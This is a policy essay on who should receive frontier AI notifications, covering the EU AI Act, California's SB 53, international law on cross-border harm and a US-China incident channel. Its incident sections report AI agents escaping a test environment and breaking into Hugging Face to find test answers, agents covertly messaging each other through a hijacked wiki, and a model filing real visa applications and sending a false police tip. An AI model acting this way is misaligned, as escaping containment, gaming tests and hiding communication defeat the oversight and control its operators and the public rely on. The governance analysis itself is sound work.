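# Who should be told about frontier AI: affected states, all states or an international body

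## What a frontier AI notification is and who receives one today

A frontier AI notification is a formal message that a company or government sends to a named recipient about a planned activity or an incident involving frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. States already send such messages in other fields. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, for example, a government must send a notification of even a single case of smallpox (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, 2026). Frontier AI has no equivalent yet. Companies report to regulators at home or in the markets where they sell, and nobody has settled whether governments elsewhere should also be told, or which ones.

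### Why the danger crosses borders

Misuse in cyberattacks is the most immediate case. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had released systems that can find weaknesses in software and infrastructure at scale, and US officials worried that attackers would use them against banks, hospitals and energy networks, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Hospitals in many countries run the same software, so a flaw that a model finds in one hospital's systems exposes the others. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly said in November 2026 that Chinese AI models had powered an attack on refrigeration systems and a blood bank in France, but the report, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, is a software vendor's news item and gives no supporting detail.

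The danger with biological weapons is that a model's advice could help someone without specialist training produce or spread a pathogen. The developer, the user and the victims may be in three different countries. Gomez and colleagues observe that the developer may see its model give this help but not see the harm, which occurs outside its systems.

Loss of control means that a model takes harmful actions that nobody told it to take. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its systems had gone rogue during testing. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder episode at Anthropic, which had set a model under test to fill in a practice copy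 of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which the department processed. The website belonged to the company's own government, but it could as easily have been a foreign ministry's. Both episodes began in testing, so a notice tied to public release might have come too late.

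### Notifying, consulting, asking consent and publishing

Notification only passes on information. Consultation adds talks afterwards about how to reduce the risk, but gives the notified state no veto. Requiring consent goes much further, because the activity cannot proceed until the recipient agrees.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares two company proposals for US domestic rules, both from June 2026, that illustrate the difference between notification and consent. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a federal body would evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Only Anthropic's version makes release depend on consent. The difference matters more between states, because a right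 of consent would give one government control over another country's industry. A government willing to accept a duty to notify might well refuse to grant a right of consent.

Public disclosure means publishing information for anyone to read, with no named recipient. California's frontier AI law, *SB 53*, combines it with notification. A large developer must post on its website a framework that covers, among other things, how it incorporates national and international standards. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, sometimes without the passages that companies describe as trade secrets.

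Notifications also differ in timing. Prior notification, which comes before a company trains or releases a model, relies on forecasts. Before training, a developer can report little more than the computing power it plans to use and the abilities it expects the model to have. Incident notification comes after a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm.

In October 2026, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, issued voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to Hoefer's summary, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight set by its operator, even if no one outside the developer is harmed. A control near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Events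 in which an outsider tricks the model into misbehaving belong to other categories.

When a notification deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the department in early October. Police criticised the delay of roughly two months, but a deadline that starts at discovery would have allowed nearly all of it.

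### An invented case

Suppose a company in State A trains a model in a data centre in State B. The company expects the model to find software flaws better than human experts, and will release it worldwide.

The state of origin is the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the risky activity takes place. Both states qualify here, because State A has authority over the company and State B has the computers on its territory. A state likely to be affected is one where another state's activity may cause significant harm. For a model of this kind, that could be almost any country, since most have banks and hospitals that run widely sold software. This case is deliberately harder than that of a factory on a river, which has only a few identifiable neighbours downstream.

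### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest binding duty of prior notification. A developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the Act's condition for "systemic risk", which depends on high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets a deadline of two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the chapter's text as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

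A developer can be required to give notice before its model exists. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, thinks developers plan their computing in advance and should estimate the total before a large training run. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the authoritative interpretation rests with the EU's Court of Justice. But the Article covers a condition that "will be met", which also suggests that notice can be due in advance.

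The developer has to supply enough information to show that the model meets the condition, and may argue against the classification. The notification need not include a forecast of who might be harmed, inside or outside the EU. Developers file with the European Commission through a platform called EU SEND, which protects the confidentiality of their submissions.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds deadlines for the companies that sign it, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Gomez and colleagues consider it a weakness that, with a partial exception for fundamental rights, an event counts as a serious incident only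 if harm has already occurred. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, says that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in. The EU rules did not then require an independent investigation or oblige the company to share the lessons with other developers.

### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead tell an authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours. The statutory text on CounselStack does not expressly limit these authorities to those in California, so one could read it to include a foreign police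 force where the people in danger live abroad. But the provision does not mention foreign authorities and would be a weak basis for a system of international warning.

The law sets a high threshold for a critical safety incident. According to Gomez and colleagues, one of the law's measures of catastrophe is an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion worth of property. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if harm follows. The only trigger they identify that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. Officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI therefore informed Brussels of an incident that, on their reading, it had no duty to report in its home state.

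California also has something close to prior notification. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which can cover unreleased models. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Lawmakers will routinely receive more general information through an annual report on the incidents the office has reviewed, with the first report due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

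New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar state laws. A company cannot assume that one notice will meet every requirement, because the state laws, the EU code and the federal arrangements use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats, as Khan points out.

### The US federal government

Federal arrangements are voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, that process also determines which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model 30 days before public release, and JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government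 access to frontier AI models* (2026) stresses that this is voluntary. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes the order as disclaiming any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

The details are hard to check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the framework, that it has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models.

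At the end of September, after the summer's break-ins, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, although its demand sounds like a legal duty. It adopted its charter at that meeting, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s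 AI task force gets to work*. The adoption began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing the channel through which companies will report.

The task force has since softened its tone. In November it discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). On 3 December its chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord remains nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes.

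A company that shares a model with the US government may also inform more officials than it expects. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department, is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

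### Whether any rule requires notice to foreign states

Suppose that State A is the United States, the company is a large Californian developer, and State B lies outside the European Union. If the training run will pass the EU threshold and the company intends to sell in Europe, it must notify the Commission, probably before training ends. It must send California its summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may offer the federal government early access. State B, which hosts the computers, receives no notification under any of these rules. Neither does a country in Africa or South America whose hospitals run software that the model can break. If criminals later use the model against one of those hospitals, and the damage is bad enough to trigger a report, the report goes to EU or Californian authorities.

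EU law in a sense makes an American company notify a foreign authority, and it can do so because the company wants to sell in the EU. A country with a small market and no AI law of its own lacks this leverage, even if its hospitals are highly exposed.

None of these rules requires a company or a government to notify a foreign state because its people are at risk. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is a diplomatic arrangement between the two governments. Gomez and colleagues have proposed criteria for when an incident calls for an international response, including whether containing it takes several countries and whether permanent damage in one jurisdiction affects others. The proposal is imperfect even on its own terms. In a trial on ten incidents, the criteria selected five for international coordination, including a case of AI-assisted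 cyber-espionage by a state, but discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. If a duty to warn foreign states about frontier AI already exists, it most likely comes from the much older general law on cross-border harm.

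## Notify the states likely to be affected

Under general international law on cross-border harm, the long-standing principle is that states should be told about activities that might harm them. The fullest version is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. It decided against attaching a list of dangerous activities, partly because fast-moving technology would soon make any list out of date. The articles can therefore cover technologies that nobody had thought of in 2001.

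### Why exposure gives a claim

People in an affected state bear a risk that their government did not approve and cannot control, and they may get little of the benefit. The Commission thought it would be unfair to let such activities go ahead without consulting that government. It also preferred prevention to compensation, because money often cannot restore what an accident has destroyed.

A warning also helps a government prepare. If it knows that a new model can break hospital software, it can press its hospitals to install fixes before the release. The government may know things that the state of origin does not, such as which outdated systems its hospitals still run. For this reason, the Commission expected information to flow in both directions.

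### From assessment to consultation

The procedure starts with a risk assessment, which the operator normally carries out under government guidelines. The government designates an authority to evaluate the assessment and accepts responsibility for its conclusions. The assessment must cover possible harm abroad to people, property and the environment.

The duty to notify depends on a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm". Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. Article 2 covers risks ranging from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disastrous harm. A model that is unlikely to help anyone spread a pathogen, but could contribute to a pandemic if it did, would be at the disastrous end of that range. The risk is judged by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, even if the developer was more optimistic.

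If the assessment indicates such a risk, article 8 requires the state of origin to give timely notice to the state likely to be affected, whether the project is private or the government's own. The notice normally goes through diplomatic channels. The state of origin must also send the assessment and the available technical information behind it, both raw data and analysis. For an AI model, that would mean test results and the reasoning used to judge the danger from them. Article 14 lets the state of origin withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets.

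The state of origin must then wait up to six months for a reply before it decides whether to authorise the activity. Under article 9, any of the states concerned can ask for consultations, which all of them must conduct in good faith. They look for a fair balance between their interests, considering factors such as the size of the risk, the value of the activity, the cost of prevention and the standards that the affected state applies to similar activities at home. So a government that lets its own companies release comparable models untested would have a weak case for demanding tests from its neighbour.

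If the talks fail, the state of origin can go ahead, but it must still take the other state's interests into account. The Commission refused to give affected states a veto. It cited an arbitral tribunal's warning in the Lake Lanoux dispute that a state with a veto might paralyse negotiations in bad faith.

Under article 11, a government that has received no notice may ask the state of origin to apply article 8, but it must document its reasons, and a vague fear is not enough. If the state of origin denies a duty to notify, it must explain why and consult if asked. During those consultations, the requesting government can ask for feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, a temporary suspension of the activity. This procedure is the strongest tool an affected state has under the articles, but it would work poorly for unreleased AI models, because a foreign government can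 hardly document the dangers of a model it does not know exists.

Under Article 12, states continue to exchange information while the activity is under way and, if necessary, after it ends. The Commission's example of a lasting danger is nuclear waste. Models whose weights anyone can download are a rough equivalent in AI, because copies stay in circulation after the developer withdraws the original.

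Articles 8 and 9 mainly concern prior notification. For emergencies, article 17 requires the state of origin to notify the states likely to be affected "without delay", which the Commission defines as immediately upon learning of the emergency. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents contains a similar duty.

### Legal status and precedents

The draft articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* by Pemmaraju (2023), the Commission's special rapporteur on the topic when it finished the text. The articles bind states only where they reflect customary international law, meaning rules that states follow because they regard them as law.

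Governments and Commission members long disagreed about what should happen when a state ignores its duties. An early outline provided that failing to take a required step would not in itself give anyone a right of action. A later rapporteur, Julio Barbosa, proposed deleting that sentence, but would have allowed redress only if the failure led to harm. Under his approach, a state that was not given a required warning would have no claim if no harm followed.

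Rulings of the International Court of Justice give firmer support to part of the underlying duty. In 1946, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. In the Corfu Channel case in 1949, the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had failed to warn the ships. The Court based the duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", a phrase the International Law Commission cites in its commentary on article 8. In 2015, in disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the Court held that if a state's environmental assessment of a planned activity confirms a risk of significant cross-border harm, it must notify and consult the state at risk where that is necessary to work out preventive measures.

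Corfu Channel is a better precedent for incident notification than for prior notification. Albania knew of a specific, existing danger that the ships were heading towards. A government that knows an AI agent is attacking a foreign hospital is in a similar position, but one that merely hosts a company training a powerful model is not.

The Espoo Convention of 1991, formally the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context, shows that prior notification can work as a routine administrative process. Its members are mostly European, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. A notice must describe the project, give any available information on its cross-border effects and state what kind of decision the government may take. It must also set a reasonable time for a reply. The assessment must explain its methods of prediction, identify gaps in knowledge and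 include a non-technical summary. These requirements would suit AI well because forecasts of what a model will be able to do are often wrong.

The Espoo Convention lists specific activities, which the Commission chose not to do. The list includes crude oil refineries, thermal power stations and plants that produce enriched nuclear fuel, but not training or releasing AI models. To cover these activities, states would have to amend the list or write a separate agreement.

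### Whether AI harm is "physical"

Article 1 limits the draft articles to harm that activities cause "through their physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies, which would have made the subject unmanageable. It also required the activity itself to have a physical quality, and the harm to result from that quality.

Its example is a stockpile of weapons. The possibility of an accidental explosion is a consequence of storing the weapons, because explosives are dangerous to keep, but the possibility that someone will use them in a war is not. This reasoning would probably exclude much deliberate misuse of AI. A criminal who uses a released model to attack a hospital abroad has made a separate choice, like the army that fires the stockpiled weapons.

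An agent that escapes from a test and attacks a hospital without instructions is closer to the accidental explosion, but the connection between the developer's computers and the hospital still runs through software. That connection is arguably physical enough if a patient dies or a blood bank loses its refrigeration, since death and spoiled blood are physical harm, unlike the effects of monetary policy. The argument is much weaker if the agent only copies private files.

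As they stand, the articles are a useful model for a new agreement on AI but an uncertain basis for a legal claim. Article 18 leaves customary law untouched, so a state facing a known and immediate danger could rely on the duty to warn from Corfu Channel without having to satisfy article 1.

Timing is another difficulty. Under Article 8, a government must delay its authorisation while it waits up to six months for a reply. States could agree on a much shorter limit for AI, but the voluntary US scheme involves no authorisation to delay. States would still need the domestic power to make a company wait.

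### Who sends the notice, and to whom

In the invented case, State A and State B are both states of origin. When jurisdictions compete, the International Law Commission gives priority to the state with territorial jurisdiction, which here would be State B, the host of the data centre. But when several states have jurisdiction at the same time, each must comply with the articles, and they should act jointly when appropriate.

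State B may know little more than how much electricity the data centre uses. A similar problem troubled the drafters after the Bhopal disaster in India, where gas escaped from a chemical plant controlled by a company based in the United States. Barbosa later proposed presuming that a government knows the risks of activities on its territory, or has the means to find out, unless there was evidence to the contrary. According to Pemmaraju, this did not address the concerns of many developing countries that hosted multinational companies. For AI, it would make more sense for State A to prepare the notice, since it can demand the company's test results, and for State B to co-sign it.

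Identifying which states to notify is harder. The Commission expected most of the activities it covered to concern only a few states, but the developer of a model that finds flaws in widely sold software cannot say before release which countries criminals will use it to attack.

The commentary on article 8 partly addresses this problem. If a state of origin has made a diligent effort but still cannot identify every affected state before it authorises an activity, it must notify the others as soon as it learns of them and has had a reasonable time to identify them. Suppose a model is already on sale when its developer discovers that attackers are using it against a type of water-treatment controller installed in 12 countries. The state of origin would then have to notify those 12 countries, even though nobody could have identified them at the start.

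This works when a few affected states are identified late, but not when nearly all of them are, because notifying almost 200 capitals separately would be slow. The Commission's commentary on article 12 suggests that where information might affect a large number of states, they may exchange it through other avenues, such as competent international organisations. The passage concerns information shared once an activity has begun, but the same reasoning applies to a first notice. If a model puts almost every state at risk, notifying the affected states means notifying all states, probably through a central body.

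Supporters of the affected-states approach can reply that many AI dangers are more local than this. After an incident, a developer's records may show which systems an agent entered, and so which state hosts the servers and which state's ministry or power company uses them. Notification could sometimes be specific even before an incident. If testing showed that a model could defeat one country's electronic identity cards, that country would be the obvious one to notify.

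Choosing recipients by exposure also ignores whether the state of origin trusts them. The country with the vulnerable identity cards might be a military rival, and the notice would tell its government what the model can do. Article 14 would let the state of origin withhold the technical details, but the Commission still expects it to give as much information as possible, including a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the harm. A government might be willing to warn a rival about an attack in progress but not to describe an unreleased model to it.

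### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of whether victims are easy to identify. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed that it was measuring its models' hacking abilities in an isolated test environment when its agents got out, reached the internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's later technical report dates the compromise to 11–13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent system had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement agencies, which it did not name. It did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and told the company. OpenAI informed the public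 on 21 July.

Much less is known about what governments were told. A White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*, but it is unclear who briefed him. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still asking OpenAI for a briefing in a letter dated 31 July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) confirms that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident.

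There is no known record of when the AI Office heard about the incident, or of OpenAI or the US government notifying any other national government, such as France or the United Kingdom. Such notices may exist, because governments rarely publish their diplomatic messages. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the US think tank IAPS, observed that what policymakers learned about the case depended on voluntary disclosure.

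It is not obvious which foreign states should have received a notice. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris. If the servers were also in the United States, the main victim was in the state of origin, and the damage to the company would not have crossed a border. But OpenAI found that the agents had also used accounts on four other online services. The owners of those accounts, and of the Hugging Face credentials that the agents picked up, could live anywhere.

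The agents also exploited a previously unknown flaw in commercial software that OpenAI was using. OpenAI reported the flaw to the vendor, but until customers installed a fix, every organisation with that software was vulnerable to attackers who might also find it. The incident therefore had a handful of direct victims but put a much larger group of people at risk, in countries that nobody had listed.

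OpenAI dealt with this by contacting companies: it told Hugging Face within a day of connecting the two events and promised to notify the owners of the other services directly. Working out which countries were involved has taken far longer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered about their summer incidents insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Among other things, it asked whether the breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU, according to a Bloomberg story cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies.

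The AI Office received a report before it knew whether Europe was affected. It has leverage because OpenAI sells in the EU. Countries without that leverage might hear from the Commission instead. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. This would help an affected state only if it had signed such an agreement beforehand.

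In another incident, in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, making about 18,000 posts. The wiki's language suggests that Germany should be notified, but it does not show where the server or the owner is. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, and two days later a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had received an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. No one had demonstrated measurable harm, so the episode might not have met the Commission's threshold of significance.

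A company that suffers an intrusion can tell its own police, as Hugging Face did, and its government may learn of the attack that way. But on 16 July Hugging Face could not have told any government that the attack came from an American company's test. Only OpenAI had the evidence to establish that, and it did so four days later. The source of an attack is the information an affected state most needs from abroad, because the state then knows whom to call to stop it.

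Under the draft articles, the US government, not OpenAI, would have had to pass that information on. It could have done so only after OpenAI told it what had happened, which no federal rule required. Arnold and Llerena doubt that US state laws required it either, mainly because the break-in may not have shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A duty to notify affected states would therefore first require a domestic rule that makes companies immediately report such incidents to their own government and list the countries where the compromised systems and their operators are.

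## Notify selected states through direct channels

Once a company has reported an incident to its own government, that government must decide whom to call first. Under the duty to notify affected states, it would call the likely victims. It could instead start with the few governments that can help stop the incident or might mistake it for an attack, whether or not their people are the most exposed. These governments may be allies, as when the United States briefed Britain on weaknesses that AI had found in widely used cryptography. In the most prominent case, though, they are rivals: the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct channel for AI incidents.

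### Containment and miscalculation

Lim and Kok (2026) point out in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the United States and China make the world's most powerful models. Their governments therefore have authority over the companies best placed to shut down a dangerous model. If an American company's agent copied itself onto rented servers in China, the Chinese authorities could order the servers' owner to disconnect them. Most other governments could do little except protect their own systems.

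The danger of miscalculation is greatest when the victim cannot tell who is responsible, as Hugging Face at first could not. If the victim had been a Chinese electricity company whose investigators traced the attack to American servers, the Chinese government might well have suspected the US government. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

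In a prompt message, Washington could name the company, list the addresses the agent had used and explain how the company was stopping it. Chinese investigators could check those details against their own records rather than having to take the American explanation on trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made the related point to Lim and Kok that the two governments need only accept that they share vulnerabilities, which they can do before they trust each other.

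Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, describes a scenario in which a model trained by a company in a third country starts accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China finds out and calls Washington, and the two may have only minutes to prevent a catastrophe. China would call because of the United States' ability to act, even if other countries were in more danger.

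### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments had not held official talks on AI since May 2024, according to Tsinghua University's centre for security studies (CISS). When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would start a dialogue, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in a statement on gov.cn.

On 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed the incident channel, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News reported in *Bessent* (2026) that the Chinese state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out US export controls on chips, and that a day after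 Bessent spoke, Beijing had still not said whether it accepted.

The United States and China reached agreement within the week. A White House fact sheet of 25 September, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, published the next day, is almost identical but refers to "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses human ability, and an official who read the American text that way could conclude that the channel does not cover most of the summer's incidents, though the difference may be only one of vocabulary.

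Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, the channel would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models. This is incident notification by the state of origin, so it would cover an American agent loose in a Chinese network, but apparently not Ruhl's case of a third country's model.

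Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would not be prior notification, because a government can explain how it tests models without revealing that a particular model is coming. Neither government has publicly promised to tell the other before its companies train or release a model.

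Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not its definition. Neither government appears to have published operating rules for the channel since then. The two leaders are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

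Much of what an official would need in order to use the channel is therefore unknown:

- **Trigger.** Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could affect national security and in November of "serious" ones. The governments have published no definition of either.
- **Operators.** They have named no office to send or receive alerts.
- **Deadline.** Bessent's remarks imply speed but set no number of hours.
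- **Content.** It is unclear whether an alert must identify the company, the model or the systems it has entered.
- **Response.** The governments have not explained what the recipient should do next, or whether consultation must follow.

They may have settled some of this privately, since governments keep most of their crisis communications secret.

Who operates the channel could determine whether a warning arrives in time. In the 2024 talks, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and China's science ministry and internet regulator were among the agencies in supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In 2026 the main negotiators, Bessent and He, are economic officials. They may be well placed to negotiate a deal between leaders, but an alert at night has to reach someone who can understand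 a technical report and knows whom to call at the company involved. Lim and Kok note that the proposal left out the private sector, although companies will usually be the first to know.

### What analysts propose

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, sets out the fullest design. They propose a standing body that would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

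Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow in scope, and if both sides see some value in them. Their plan would also supply much of what the announced channel lacks. Shared definitions would provide a trigger, and the reviews would let the recipient ask what went wrong.

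*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists possible triggers for notification, including the theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards and significant loss of control. It also recommends a reporting window of about 72 hours, similar to the one in New York's RAISE Act. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished the article from Forbes and does not necessarily endorse it.

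That window is meant for companies reporting incidents, not for messages between Washington and Beijing. If a company had 72 hours to tell its government, and the government then had another 72 to tell its counterpart, six days could pass. This might be acceptable for a report on an incident's causes, but it would be far too slow to prevent a mistaken retaliation. A better rule would require a government to send a short alert as soon as it learns that its country's model is active in the other country's systems, and the details within 72 hours.

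Not every item on the list suits China as a recipient, either. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China denied this. If someone stole an American model's weights, US officials might suspect China and would have little reason to tell it what they knew. An autonomous cyberattack on a Chinese company is a much better trigger for notification, because China would already know about the damage and lack only the explanation.

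Ruhl would extend notification beyond incidents, with an agreement that could require each country to notify the other of major training runs and new military systems that use AI. This is the clearest proposal for prior notification between the two powers, and probably the hardest to get accepted. The proposal is modeled on a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that covered planned missile launches as well as nuclear accidents. But announcing a missile launch reveals little, because the other side's satellites and radar can detect it within minutes. A training run is much easier to hide, and a notice could reveal how far ahead a company is.

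Other proposals start with smaller steps. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would start with methods for testing models for extreme risks. Neither step would warn anyone of an incident, but officials who had already compared tests would find it easier to understand each other's alerts.

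### Lessons from earlier hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. The Soviet ambassador in Washington had relied on a telegraph company's messenger to collect his reports. Leaders later used the hotline to try to calm crises, including the Six-Day War of 1967 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, as Ruhl recounts.

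The nuclear risk reduction centres are a closer model for routine notification. Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union opened one centre at the State Department in Washington and one at the defence ministry in Moscow. Duty officers there exchange standard notices, so leaders need not take part. A 1988 agreement required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications through the centres under the New START arms treaty alone, before Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

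These rules specified in advance who sends a notice, when, and with what information, all of which is still undecided for the AI channel. Frequent messages also show that the line works and that someone is answering it. An AI channel reserved for serious incidents might go unused for months and then get its first real test in an emergency, so regular practice messages would help.

The record of direct lines between the United States and China is weaker. The two countries set up a hotline in 1998 and a military telephone link in 2008. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok. Ruhl adds that China ignored crisis lines during the 2023 dispute over its balloon in American airspace. But in 2020, when China's armed forces feared an attack, US officials reportedly used the military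 link to assure China that none was coming. At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They will need to decide which line to use when an incident involves both civilian and military systems.

### Two powers holding everyone's warnings

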